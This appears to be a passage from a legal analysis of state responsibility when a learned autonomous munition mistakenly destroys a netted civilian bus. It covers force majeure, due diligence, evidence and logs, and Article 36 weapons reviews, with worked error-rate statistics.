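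This helps the army a little, because the developers acted in good faith and tested the classifier seriously. But conduct can rule out the excuse without being wrongful, because the International Law Commission's drafting committee deliberately deleted the word "wrongful". The army bought the classifier, and its commander launched a munition that nobody could recall once the link had failed. A tribunal would probably consider those actions a substantial role, even if every decision was reasonable at the time.

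The most relevant arbitral case, *Libyan Arab Foreign Investment Company v. Burundi*, is only a partial match. The tribunal rejected force majeure because the supposed impossibility resulted from Burundi's unilateral decision. Albader recounts that Burundi had expelled the Libyans living there. Burundi intended that result, whereas the army did not intend to hit a bus.

### Did the state assume the risk?

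Albader relies most heavily on the second exclusion. She argues that a state that deploys an autonomous weapon, even after taking every precaution, has accepted that the weapon might malfunction or that someone might hijack it. In her view, the state's plea would therefore fail even if it satisfied every other element.

Under the commentary's stricter test, a state can assume a risk by its conduct, but only if the assumption is "unequivocal and directed towards those to whom the obligation is owed". When the army launches a munition with a known error rate of 0.2%, it risks other people's lives, but it does not tell the enemy state, or a neighbouring one, that it will answer for every error. A public declaration accepting responsibility for all strikes by its autonomous weapons would come much closer to meeting this test.

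Albader draws an analogy with the treaty on damage caused by space objects, which makes a launching state absolutely liable for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight. But states expressly accepted that risk by treaty, and they have no such treaty for autonomous weapons. She also urges states to adopt a framework making clear that they assume all the risks of these weapons, which suggests that existing law does not already make this clear. Much of her argument is about the danger of letting states escape responsibility, which is a good reason to create a new rule but weak evidence that the rule already exists.

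She also makes a narrower, more persuasive argument. She cites a European Parliament committee's draft report that would require human control over military AI, so that people could disable it if something unforeseen happened. She argues that states that give up this control assume the risk of unforeseen events. If the commander could have set the munition to abandon its attack when the link failed and chose not to, the army's plea would be very weak. Under the present text, however, that choice counts more naturally as the state's own conduct than as an unequivocal assumption of risk.

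### Force majeure in war

Some lawyers think force majeure can never excuse violations of IHL, because treaties make a state responsible for "all acts" of its armed forces. Albader disagrees, pointing out that Germany's 1992 military manual protects enemy ships from confiscation if force majeure prevented them from leaving port. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has given reasons why the other five excuses may not apply to the Geneva Conventions, but has not mentioned force majeure.

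She also relies on the *Lighthouses* arbitration, in which Greece had requisitioned a French company's lighthouse in 1915 and enemy action later destroyed it. The tribunal refused to order its restoration, on grounds of force majeure. The case shows that states can plead force majeure over events in wartime, but the enemy, not Greece, destroyed the lighthouse.

Albader's last argument is that distinction and three other basic principles of IHL are peremptory norms, and the Articles do not excuse breaches of such norms. In 1996, the ICJ called the fundamental rules of IHL "intransgressible", which may not mean quite the same as peremptory. But in 2022 the Commission included the basic rules of IHL in a list of peremptory norms. If distinction is one of those rules, the plea fails in the bus case whatever the court decides about foreseeability and control. This is her strongest argument, and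 it applies equally to weapons without AI. It fits poorly with her view that force majeure could sometimes apply in war, because it would leave very few wartime cases for the excuse to cover. A state could still plead force majeure if a storm blew a munition into a neighbour's airspace.

### The clause that the Commission dropped

An earlier version of the rule would have suited the army better. The International Law Commission (1979) adopted draft Article 31 under the heading of force majeure and fortuitous event. It covered a state that could not perform its obligation, and also one that could not know its conduct was contrary to that obligation. The commander could have chosen not to launch, but could hardly have known that the munition would attack a bus.

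The second part, which referred to knowledge, was dropped in 1999, two years before the International Law Commission adopted the final Articles. Crawford told the Commission that the reference was confusing and subjective, because international law does not generally require a state to know that its conduct is wrongful. In *Corfu Channel*, Albania had to know about the mines to be responsible, but it did not have to know that its failure to warn ships was unlawful.

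This reasoning does not defeat the army's plea, because the army was ignorant of a fact, not of the law. Crawford considered a factual case, in which an unforeseen navigation system error takes an aircraft into another state's territory. He thought the drafting could deal with it, *assuming* that it deserved an excuse at all. He also agreed with France that fortuitous events needed no separate mention, since Article 31 would cover any that amounted to force majeure.

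The Commission therefore did not clearly rule out factual ignorance as an excuse for a state. But the final text requires that it was impossible for the state to perform its obligation, and an army that could have held its fire can seldom show that. If a failure was unforeseeable, the army's ignorance better supports the argument that it made a reasonable mistake and committed no breach.

### Distress and necessity

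Distress, under Article 24, covers an official who has no other reasonable way to save their own life or the lives of people in their care. It has mostly protected the crews of ships and aircraft that entered foreign territory in an emergency. It does not cover the strike on the bus, because the stray munition had no crew and hitting the bus saved nobody. The excuse is also unavailable if the act is likely to create a comparable or greater danger.

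Necessity, under Article 25, requires that the act was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Even if the army had to stop the armoured vehicles, destroying a bus did not help to stop them. The army also cannot use Article 25 to add a general exception for military need, because those who wrote the rules of IHL had already taken military necessity into account.

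### Compensation after a successful excuse

If a state succeeded in pleading force majeure, the excuse would last only as long as the situation that justified it. Under Article 27, the state would then have to comply with the obligation again.

Article 27 also leaves open whether a state with a valid excuse must compensate for material loss. Crawford wanted compensation in cases of distress and necessity. He thought a state that pleads necessity should bear the cost because it acts for its own interests. He told the International Law Commission that he had not envisaged compensation for force majeure. The final article applies to all the excuses but does not specify when a state owes compensation. The commentary leaves that to agreement between the state relying on the excuse and the states affected. "Material loss" is narrower than the damage covered after a wrongful act, so it would probably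 exclude the families' grief. Even compensation for their financial losses would depend on an agreement between governments that might still be at war.

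## What does due diligence require, and how could a failure of care be proved?

If the strike on the bus was a reasonable mistake, it probably did not breach the rule of distinction, and the army needs no excuse for it. The claimant can then challenge what the state did before the launch and after any earlier failure. The usual standard for that conduct is due diligence, which requires reasonable efforts to prevent harm but does not require those efforts to succeed.

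### Duties of effort and duties of result

An obligation of result requires a state to achieve a particular outcome, while an obligation of conduct requires it to make a proper effort. Bo and colleagues give the duty to criminalise war crimes as an example of an obligation of result. A state without such a law is in breach, even if its ministers tried hard to pass one. Teaching soldiers IHL is an obligation of conduct, so a state that trains them properly does not breach it merely because one of them later commits a crime.

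The distinction is less sharp in practice. Oyarzábal (2026) argues in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law* that once a rule specifies what diligence involves, doing those things becomes the result a court looks for. If diligence requires a ministry to test a contractor's software update before installing it, a ministry that ran no test has failed to exercise diligence, whatever its intentions. A missing test is also much easier to prove than a general lack of care.

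### Where a duty of care over weapons comes from

The oldest precedent is the *Alabama* arbitration. During the American Civil War, Britain let the warship *Alabama* leave a British shipyard, and the ship went on to attack Union merchant vessels for the Confederacy. The 1871 Treaty of Washington, which set the rules for the arbitration, expressly required neutral states to exercise due diligence. In 1872 the arbitrators held that Britain had not done so. They thought a neutral's care should be in proportion to the risk its failure would create for the states at war.

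In today's law of war, the best source for a duty of due diligence is common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions. Several authorities treat its duty to ensure respect for the law this way. Bo and colleagues report that lawyers disagree about whether the duty extends to the conduct of other states, but generally agree that a state must ensure respect by its own armed forces, which is enough for the bus case. It is debatable whether common Article 1 covers IHL outside the Conventions, but Additional Protocol I repeats the duty for its own rules, including those on targeting.

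Two ICJ judgments are often cited to support a wider duty to prevent harm. In 1946, mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania, damaged two British destroyers and killed more than forty sailors. The Court never established who had laid the mines. It held Albania responsible in 1949 because a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states, and Albania had warned nobody. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a background note from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), identifies two conditions in the judgment, that the state knew of the potential harm and that reasonable action could have prevented or reduced it.

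In *Bosnian Genocide*, the Court found that Serbia had breached its duty to try to prevent the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica, although it did not attribute the massacre itself to Serbia. That duty arose once Serbia learned, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. Serbia had influence over the Bosnian Serb forces but did not try to use it. The Court added that a state cannot defend itself by proving that its efforts would have failed.

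Both cases concerned harm done by someone other than the state. A state has far more control over a munition that its own army bought and launched, so it would be odd to expect less care from the state there. But this is an argument by analogy, and in *Bosnian Genocide* the Court warned that it was not stating a rule for every duty to prevent.

### How strict is the standard?

In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the ICJ quoted *Bosnian Genocide* and called the standard of due diligence "stringent". According to the opinion, States must take more care as harm becomes more probable or more serious. They must actively look for the scientific information they need to assess a risk, and the standard can rise as knowledge improves. They should use readily available technology that reduces the risk, and apply "prudence and caution" when using technology that creates new risks. They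 must also consider the combined effect of activities that seem harmless one at a time.

The last point, applied to weapons, would help a claimant where the rule of proportionality does not. A court that followed the climate opinion could ask whether the state, before adopting the weapon, had assessed the total civilian deaths expected from all its launches.

It is unclear how much of the opinion applies outside environmental law. The Court called the standard stringent because science had established the risk to the climate beyond dispute, whereas nobody had identified the danger to netted buses. Oyarzábal warns against using environmental law as a template for all due diligence. In *Due Diligence in International Law*, a talk to the Council of Europe's legal advisers, Ridings (2025) notes that the Court did not explain what a stringent standard requires beyond an ordinary one. The link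 between care and risk is easier to apply elsewhere than the "stringent" standard, because the *Alabama* arbitrators had already made that link in a case about war.

The ILC took up due diligence as a topic in May 2025 and appointed Penelope Ridings as special rapporteur, the member who prepares its reports. She has asked whether due diligence is a duty in its own right or only a way of measuring compliance with other duties, and whether it brings fault back into a body of law from which the ILC Articles had removed it. The Commission debated her first report in July 2026, and its official guide to the topic, *Due diligence in international law*, lists it as work in progress. Ridings writes in *International Law Commission*, a page about her work there, that the General Assembly's legal committee would take up the report from 26 October 2026 and that governments have been asked for examples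 of their practice. For now, a claim over the bus is safer if it rests on an established duty, such as common Article 1, than on due diligence alone.

### What the state should have known

Duties of diligence depend on what the state knew or should have known. If nobody could have expected even the general type of failure, and no reasonable test would have revealed it, the state has not been careless and has breached none of these duties.

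Bo and colleagues quote a 2021 paper in which the US government said that unintended harm from an accident or equipment malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". In 2017, Switzerland had written that states remain responsible for "unlawful acts and resulting harm" caused by their autonomous weapons, including through malfunction. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because Switzerland was referring to acts that are already unlawful, not classing every malfunction as unlawful.

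Bo and colleagues also cite "normal accident" theory, which holds that complex, tightly connected systems will eventually have accidents. A state could use this to argue that no amount of care would have saved the bus. But if accidents are bound to happen, the state also knows this and can prepare for failures that it cannot predict individually.

### The duty to find out

The better reply to a plea of ignorance is that due diligence includes trying to reduce that ignorance. The ILC took this view in its 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities. Under its commentary, the duty covers activities already known to be risky and also requires the state to take continuing steps to identify others. The climate opinion's duty to seek information supports the same view.

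Testing is the obvious precaution for a learned weapon, but a test result is less exact than it looks. In the developers' tests, the classifier made 3 errors on 1,500 civilian vehicles. At the usual 95% confidence level, that is compatible with a true error rate anywhere between about 0.04% and 0.6%, even if the road is just like the test range. A careful state would plan for the higher figure. It would also keep testing after delivery, because traffic can change while the software stays the same. The army could photograph civilian vehicles near the front every month and run the images through a stored copy of the classifier. Drivers had begun using netting only a few weeks before the strike, so a monthly check might or might not have caught the problem in time.

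Other measures work even when nobody knows what will go wrong. If the army halves the search time, the munition meets roughly half as many civilian vehicles, which roughly halves the expected number of wrong matches whatever the error rate. A smaller search area has a similar effect. An off-switch helps only while the link works, so a setting that makes the munition abandon its attack when it loses contact matters for due diligence as well as for the rule on precautions. If the state could easily have included that setting but didn't, the omission is the strongest evidence of a lack of care before the first strike.

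Bo and colleagues trace several duties to a weapon's development. States must provide legal advisers to their armed forces, which suggests involving those advisers in the design of a weapon that is programmed in advance. States must also teach their forces IHL, which arguably includes teaching users how a particular autonomous weapon behaves. A legal weapons review is another such measure. Bo and colleagues also suggest that engineers list possible failures during development, so that investigators can later tell an accident from a culpable error. Boutin goes further and argues for "compliance by design", under which a state incurs responsibility if it fails to ensure that developers build its legal obligations into the system, even before anyone uses it.

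The law gives little guidance on how much a state must do to fulfil all these duties. Bo and colleagues found no clear measure of when a state has failed to perform them. They add that other states rarely complain of such a failure unless it leads to an unlawful attack, because until then it has usually injured nobody.

Due diligence also helps a court decide whether it may combine what different people knew. For example, intelligence analysts may have had photographs of netted buses, while developers understood how the classifier could fail. Bo and colleagues report the view that states have a "meta-responsibility" to organise their chain of command so that it can comply with IHL. On that view, a state that had no way to pass test results and field reports between the two groups could not rely on their ignorance of each other's work. If it had a sensible procedure and the photographs had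 simply not been reviewed yet, it probably took enough care.

A state's duty to monitor has limits. UNIDIR notes that a group of government experts on cyber security decided in 2021 that states need not monitor all activity on networks in their territory. By comparison, an army has far fewer munitions to track, and it chose to use them. But due diligence takes a state's means into account, and a poor state under attack may be unable to run monthly tests.

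### The second bus

Suppose the army kept using the same software, and three weeks later another munition destroyed a second netted bus on a different road.

The army had no report of such an error before the first strike. The claim that the state lacked diligence is weak unless the claimant can show that a feasible safeguard, such as a setting to abandon the attack, was missing.

After the first strike, the army knew that its munition had destroyed a bus, but that alone did not prove a new defect. If the army had launched 200 of these munitions and each had encountered one civilian vehicle, the known error rate of 0.2% would have given a 33% chance of at least one wrong match (1 − 0.998²⁰⁰). The army might in good faith have attributed the strike to this known error rate, but it still had a reason to investigate and knew where to start.

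The investigators could find out whether netting mattered without the munition's destroyed computer, because the army had other copies of the same frozen classifier. The army could have hung netting on a bus, driven it up the same hill at dusk and filmed it with the same type of camera. If the classifier mistook such a bus for an armoured vehicle three times in ten, ten separate drives would have had about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of revealing at least one error. The developers would have needed about 1,500 trials for a similar chance of finding an error that occurs in 0.2% of cases. The second strike should be judged differently mainly because the first had made a very difficult search easy.

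The army did not need to understand the cause before acting. In *Corfu Channel*, Albania's responsibility depended on whether it knew about the mines, regardless of whether it knew who had laid them. While the investigation continued, the army could have warned commanders about netted buses or kept the munition off roads that buses used. It could also have raised the attack threshold from 0.90 to 0.95. The first bus scored 0.94, so this would have spared it, but the munition would also have missed more armoured vehicles. Due diligence would not necessarily oblige an army at war to withdraw the weapon, but doing nothing for three weeks would be hard to defend. If the second strike had come an hour after the first, before any warning could reach the other unit, the army would have a good defence.

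The second commander may be blameless in either case. If nobody passed on a warning, the commander could still reasonably believe that the munition was safe to use on the road. The failure was by the people higher up who received the report of the first strike and did not act on it. They are also state organs, so the claimant can rely on their omission.

A third strike on a netted vehicle would be hard to defend. If one in twenty civilian vehicles near the front had netting, and errors hit vehicles at random, the first two wrong strikes would both hit netted vehicles only once in 400 times. After the second strike, the army should therefore treat netting as the likely cause, even if its engineers cannot explain why it causes errors.

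States must investigate suspected war crimes and suppress other violations of IHL, but Bo and colleagues found no agreed rules on how to do so. Many armies assess the damage after every strike, and some also run safety investigations after technical failures. Critics say investigators miss patterns because they treat each incident separately. Bo and colleagues therefore recommend using administrative investigations more, since these look for faults in an organisation whether or not anyone is suspected of a crime. This is sensible advice for a learned weapon, because the danger to the second bus came from a pattern rather than from any one person.

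### Who has to prove what?

A state that brings a claim normally has to prove the facts it relies on, but in the bus case most of those facts are in the other side's files.

Britain had a similar problem in *Corfu Channel*, where it could not show directly that Albania knew about the mines. The Court refused to presume knowledge merely because the mines were in Albanian waters, or to shift the burden of proof. But because Albania had exclusive control of the area, the Court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. It gave special weight to a series of facts that together led to a single conclusion. Albania had been watching the channel closely, and naval experts who visited the coast concluded that its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines there. The Court inferred that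 the Albanian government must have known.

The Court was discussing control over territory, but its reasoning applies at least as well to control over software and test records. For the strike on the second bus, the claimant could prove that the army had received a report of the first strike, that both munitions carried the same version of the software, that both buses had netting, and that commanders had received no new instructions. These facts support an inference that the state should have known of the danger, though they would not if only the first strike had occurred.

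It is especially hard to prove that an army did *not* do something, such as run a test. In the *Diallo* case of 2010, about a Guinean businessman whom the Congo had detained and expelled, the ICJ held that a claimant need not always prove that something was not done, because a public authority can usually produce documents showing that it followed the proper procedure. By the same reasoning, a ministry that says it tested an update should be able to produce the test report. But *Diallo* concerned the treatment of a person in custody, and a court might be less willing to expect complete records from an army in combat.

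The required strength of proof also depends on how grave the allegation is. In *Bosnian Genocide*, the Court required "fully conclusive" evidence that a state had committed genocide, and a high level of certainty that a state had failed to prevent genocide. A claim that an army was careless about a software defect is less grave, so a court may accept somewhat weaker evidence. A claimant therefore has another reason to allege a lack of care rather than a deliberate attack.

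### What the logs can show

Autonomous weapons could make some of this easier to prove. A munition can record its position, its software version, the commands it receives, its camera images and the score it gives each object. A human gunner leaves no comparable record. Bo and colleagues quote a British statement that such recording might even improve accountability, and compare it with proposals for flight recorders in self-driving cars.

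A log could show that the classifier gave the bus a score of 0.94, but not why. If investigators have the image, they can partly fill this gap by digitally removing the netting, running the edited image through a stored copy of the classifier, and checking whether the score falls below 0.90. If it does, they have good evidence that the netting mattered, though not a full account of how the network combined it with the hot engine. This test works because the software was frozen. If a weapon kept learning in the field, investigators would need a copy of the software as it was at the moment of the strike.

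In the bus example no image survived, but the army's systems would still hold the time of the launch, the search area, the threshold and the software version. A state can foresee that an exploding munition will destroy its log, so it could have the munition send short reports while the link lasts. International law does not clearly require this. But a state that could easily have kept a record and did not has little ground to object when a court draws inferences from other evidence.

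Investigators can learn from the logs that the commander set a thirty-minute limit, but not whether the commander had read the manual or understood the error rate. For that, they need training records, orders and interviews. They also need some assurance that nobody has altered the logs, since the state under suspicion usually holds the only copy.

### Secrecy

States rarely volunteer such material. Bo and colleagues point out that a state need not share the details of its internal investigations, and that outside investigators generally depend on its cooperation unless they act under a binding decision of the UN Security Council. The army's own investigators may therefore be the only people who can examine a log.

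The ICJ can ask a state for documents and formally note a refusal, but it has been cautious about drawing conclusions from one. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy to produce orders concerning its ships' passage through the channel. The Court said it could draw no conclusion from the refusal that differed from what the events had shown. In *Bosnian Genocide*, Serbia supplied minutes of its Supreme Defence Council with passages blacked out. Bosnia asked the Court to demand the full text, but the Court declined because Bosnia already had a great deal of other evidence.

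The commission that decided the Mekele bombing case was stricter, and counted Eritrea's refusal to identify its pilots as evidence against Eritrea. That approach is fairer when the claimant can't get the evidence elsewhere. An army may have good reason to keep its classifier secret, since an enemy who studied it could learn how to make it misclassify images. But the army could let a few experts, bound to secrecy, run agreed images through the software and report only the scores.

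### Malfunction, tampering or intent

Even good records may not show whether the classifier made an ordinary error, an enemy interfered with it, or someone in the army wanted to kill the passengers.

Investigators can detect some interference by comparing the software in other munitions from the same batch with the version the developers delivered. This would not reveal sabotage of the training images, because the delivered version would already be corrupted. Investigators would have to search the images for tampering, which might be hard to recognise. To make the classifier associate netting with armour, an enemy might have chosen images in which only armoured vehicles had netting, which is the kind of set the developers had innocently collected.

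Intent is hard to prove because an officer who had learned about the defect could launch the munition at a road full of netted buses and later blame the software. Bo and colleagues report disagreement about whether autonomous weapons make intent easier or harder to trace. Some think complex code hides it. Others reply that users must specify in advance what the weapon should attack, which leaves a record of what they wanted. Here that record would be misleading, because the officer would have specified armoured vehicles. Better evidence would be the choice of road, the absence of any report of armour there, and what the officer had been told about earlier strikes.

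A claimant does not always have to choose between these explanations. The state is responsible whether the army meant to hit the second bus or carelessly ignored the first, just as Albania was responsible whoever had laid the mines. But the claimant must rule out the explanations under which the state did nothing wrong, mainly a reasonable mistake and an enemy takeover that the army could not have prevented.

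## Can a legal weapons review detect failures nobody foresees?

The state's reviewers approved the munition two years before the strike on the bus. If a competent review would have revealed the problem with netting, the claimant could base a case on the reviewers' failure to find it, even if everyone took proper care on the day of the attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states party to carry out such reviews, and is one of the few IHL rules that apply in peacetime as well as in war.

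### What Article 36 requires

A state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether using it would be illegal "in some or all circumstances" under the Protocol or any other international law that binds that state. "Methods" are the ways a force uses its weapons. Lawyers now usually take "means" to include equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. The classifier would therefore need a review even if the ministry had bought it separately from the munition.

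Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, explains that the duty to review a weapon begins as soon as a state studies it, although the review at that stage can be brief. A state that buys a weapon cannot rely on the manufacturer's assurances or another state's approval. In a 2006 guide to these reviews, the ICRC advises states to review a weapon before they sign a production or purchase contract, and again if they modify it.

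Article 36 leaves the review procedure to each state. The ICRC infers that a state needs at least a formal procedure and a standing body, but Buchan thinks a temporary committee or a single official would be enough if they have the legal expertise. No international body checks the results, as the advocacy group Article 36 (2016) points out, and states have no common standards for conducting reviews. According to the ICRC, a party must share its review procedures with the other parties but can keep its findings secret.

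### Normal or expected use

The drafters did not intend the words "all circumstances" to oblige reviewers to think of everything. In 1975, the committee working on the article reported that a state must consider a weapon's "normal or expected use" but need not foresee every possible misuse, because people can misuse almost any weapon.

The *Commentary on the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977*, the standard commentary on the Protocol, edited by Sandoz, Swinarski and Zimmermann (1987), takes the same view. This scholarly work does not bind governments, but most of its authors attended the drafting conference with the ICRC's delegation. Under its test, which weapons-review specialists Alec Tattersall and Damian Copeland quote in their chapter in Liivoja and Väljataga, reviewers judge the weapon's normal use "as anticipated at the time of evaluation".

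The commander used the munition much as the reviewers had expected, so the strike on the bus was not a misuse. It still falls largely outside the review, because nobody at the time anticipated civilian vehicles under netting, and reviewers who had to predict every change in civilian life would never finish.

But an Article 36 review must consider foreseeable kinds of failure. The ICRC tells reviewers to examine the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, including its failure rates, so the classifier's 0.2% error rate belonged in the review. Reviewers can miss the particular trigger for a failure without breaching Article 36.

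*Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*, part of a 2025 series from the Lieber Institute, the law institute at the US Military Academy, takes a stricter view that reviewers must fully understand the system and be able to foresee its effects in normal use. Taken literally, that would rule out almost every learned classifier, since nobody can list how one will respond to every scene. Tattersall and Copeland, writing about autonomous cyber weapons, set a more workable minimum, which is that the weapon's effects must be predictable or the state must be able to limit them. If reviewers cannot properly analyse some of the expected uses, the state will probably have to restrict or forbid the weapon.

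### Does the duty bind every state?

More than 170 states are party to the Protocol. The others, including the United States and Israel, have the duty only if it is also customary law.

Courts sometimes infer custom from very wide participation in a treaty, especially if an earlier treaty contained the same rule. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 provided for some review of new weapons. But Buchan sees two difficulties with inferring custom here. First, he cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews, so most parties probably do not comply. Jevglevskaja, in *International Law and Weapons Review*, also regrets the poor implementation of Article 36. Second, as more states join a treaty, fewer remain outside it whose practice could show what states accept without a treaty obligation. Buchan therefore gives particular weight to the two non-parties known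 to review their weapons. The United States conducts reviews as a matter of policy and has said that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel praises reviews as the best way to ensure that it uses only lawful weapons, but does not call them a customary obligation.

Another argument derives the duty from rules that every state accepts. The ICRC reasons that states may not use illegal weapons, so a responsible state has to check its new ones. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017) describes Article 36 as codifying the customary duty to carry out legal obligations in good faith. Buchan relies on the duty in common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions to ensure respect for IHL. He concludes that it requires states to review a weapon before fielding it, but not while studying or developing it, and only for compliance with IHL. Tattersall and Copeland report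 academic support for a similarly narrow customary duty. It would cover weapons and other means of warfare, but not methods, and reviewers would check only whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering or is indiscriminate.

The narrow duty is more convincing because it adds little to what states already accept. A state that fields a munition without knowing whether it can tell soldiers from civilians is hardly ensuring respect for IHL. In the bus example, even this duty would require a non-party to examine the main problem, though the non-party would mostly avoid the earlier reviews and the check against other branches of law, such as human rights.

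### A review of the munition

Tattersall and Copeland suggest that reviewers start with the weapon's design, performance and expected use, and then turn to the law. The munition's expected use is to attack armoured vehicles on roads with little civilian traffic. No treaty specifically bans this kind of weapon, and an ordinary explosive charge is unlikely to cause unnecessary suffering in the legal sense.

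The lawyers' main difficulty is deciding whether a commander could direct the munition at military objectives, as the rule of distinction requires, in the conditions where the army expects to use it. Proportionality and precautions depend mostly on the individual attack, but Buchan thinks reviewers must also consider whether a weapon makes those rules harder to follow. This munition does, because nobody can call off an attack after the video link fails. The ICRC says reviewers should also consider the "Martens clause", which refers to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Buchan regards that clause as an aid to interpreting other rules, not as a separate ground for rejecting a weapon.

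The lawyers need the engineers' help to answer the question about distinction. The engineers' file describes the training images, the test results and the check for whether the system relies on the background. Buchan warns that good results without a technical explanation may be "more luck than judgement". He adds that someone could alter a school bus so that a system mistakes it for a military transport vehicle. In the bus example, the drivers produced a similar effect by accident.

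The reviewers might have exposed the weakness by asking which visible features appeared in only one category of training image. Netting was one, because only armoured vehicles had it. The engineers could then have hung netting on some civilian vehicles and filmed them. The ICRC recommends that reviewers have the power to order such tests. The reviewers would have needed only to notice that the training images showed no civilian vehicle under netting, not to predict what bus drivers would do two years later.

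However, a full list might include hundreds of features, most of them harmless. A test with a few netted cars might also have missed the classifier's mistake, which occurred only when a car had both netting and a hot rear engine.

Besides approving or rejecting a weapon, reviewers can ask for changes to its design or attach conditions, which the army then writes into its rules of engagement or operating procedures. Vincent Boulanin recommended such conditions in a 2015 paper for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, because a weapon may be lawful in one environment and unlawful in another. Buchan gives the example of an unmanned vehicle that distinguishes civilians well at low speed in good weather but poorly at high speed on rough ground. Its reviewers could give commanders a checklist of suitable operating conditions. If the engineers cannot show that a system is predictable, Buchan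 would consider stricter limits, such as purely defensive use or constant human control. If those are inadequate, the state is not allowed to deploy it.

The only warnings in the munition's manual were about snow and heavy smoke, conditions in which it had known weaknesses. The reviewers could also have guarded against unknown weaknesses by requiring a recent reconnaissance report or a setting that made the munition abandon its attack if it lost the link.

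The reviewers could also have told commanders and intelligence staff what the tests had left out. For example, they could have noted in the manual that the engineers had tested no civilian vehicles under netting. The note would have meant little at first, but it might later have alarmed the intelligence analyst who photographed netted buses.

### What tests can show

A weapon can pass every test and still fail often enough to matter in war. Suppose engineers run *n* independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the 95% confidence level, they can rule out any rate that makes this chance smaller than 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

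After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit is therefore 0.1%. If that were the true rate, the chance of at least one failure in 500 engagements would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. The true rate may be much lower, but these trials cannot show that it is. To show with the same confidence that the chance of any failure in 500 engagements is below 5%, the engineers would need about 29,000 trials without a failure. They could run that many images through a classifier, but an army is unlikely to fly 29,000 munitions in a test.

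The evidence in the bus example is weaker. Even if all forty test flights went perfectly, the failure rate could still be about 7%. The overall figures are also a poor guide to the error rate for any one type of vehicle. Suppose 20 of the 1,500 civilian vehicles were buses, and the classifier correctly rejected all of them. The upper limit on the error rate for buses would still be about 14%. The engineers had no trials of buses under netting, so they could not set an upper limit on the error rate for those.

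The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Two hundred frames of the same lorry driving past the same camera are much closer to one trial than to 200. Engineers who count each frame as a separate trial will greatly overestimate how precisely they know the failure rate.

A further assumption is that test conditions resemble those in the field, and more trials of the same kind cannot correct for a difference. According to *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), data scientists commonly split one collection of images at random, train a classifier on one part and test it on the other. This shows how well the classifier handles more images from that collection. If the collection contains no netted buses, the test cannot show how the classifier would handle them.

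A small change in traffic can greatly alter the error rate. Suppose one civilian vehicle in fifty near the front is now a netted bus, and the classifier mistakes three in ten of these buses for armoured vehicles. If the error rate for all other civilian vehicles is still 0.2%, the overall rate is 0.98 × 0.002 + 0.02 × 0.3, or about 0.8%. That is about four times the rate the reviewers accepted, although the software has not changed.

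Article 36 sets no maximum error rate or required level of confidence. The lawyers must judge whether the evidence is good enough for the expected use, so they need to know which vehicles and conditions a reported error rate covers.

### Software that changes after approval

The developers froze the munition's software, so the version that struck the bus was the one the reviewers had approved. But armies may not always be able to leave software unchanged. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describes a scenario from a May 2025 symposium. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and the army's sensors no longer recognise the tanks as targets. The army may need to update its software within hours to keep up.

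Retraining could solve that problem but create another. If every new training image with tyres shows a tank, the updated classifier might label a farmer's trailer loaded with old tyres as a tank, and the weapon might attack it.

Whether the retrained munition needs another review depends on what counts as "new". The ICRC's guide extends the duty to weapons that a state modifies after they have passed a review, which could cover any update. Buchan requires a material change. Modifying defensive software so that it can pursue an enemy into the enemy's own networks would qualify, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. An update that lets a weapon attack without human authorisation would also clearly need another review. The Lieber Institute's *Diverging Standards in the Legal Review of LAWS* gives the example of such an update to Fury, an American system that will probably need human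 approval for its attacks at first.

Retraining is harder to classify because the weapon keeps the same purpose. Under US Army policy, the original legal opinion becomes invalid if soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects. McKee and Colclough want the army to decide when retraining on new enemy tactics counts as such a change.

A sensible criterion would be whether the evidence behind the approval still applies to the new version. Retraining can change a classifier's response to any image, including images that have nothing to do with tyres. A serious loss of accuracy on civilian vehicles ought to count as material under Buchan's approach, but only testing would reveal it. Every retrained version therefore needs a technical test, though not necessarily a full legal review. The engineers could rerun the original test images, add new ones and compare the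 errors for each type of vehicle. If the weapon had become worse at recognising any civilian type, they would send it back to the lawyers, even if its average accuracy had improved.

Some states and scholars would go further and have such weapons reviewed throughout their working lives. Buchan cites a 2023 article by Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders as one work that supports this, but he does not think Article 36 requires it. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* explains that older review practices may be inadequate because reviewers used to deal with fairly static software, whereas learning systems need far more testing and data.

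Continuous review would mean recording every software version and its test results, sampling images from the field and investigating wrong matches. Somebody would also need the authority to suspend use of the weapon. Unlike Buchan's test, continuous review could detect changes in the weapon's surroundings. When drivers began using netting, the munition did not change in any way that could have triggered another review.

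The ICRC takes a middle position. It says a state should carry out a new review when "new evidence comes to light on the operational performance or effects" of a weapon, even after buying it. This clearly covers the second bus, but it would have helped the first only if somebody had recognised the importance of the analyst's photographs.

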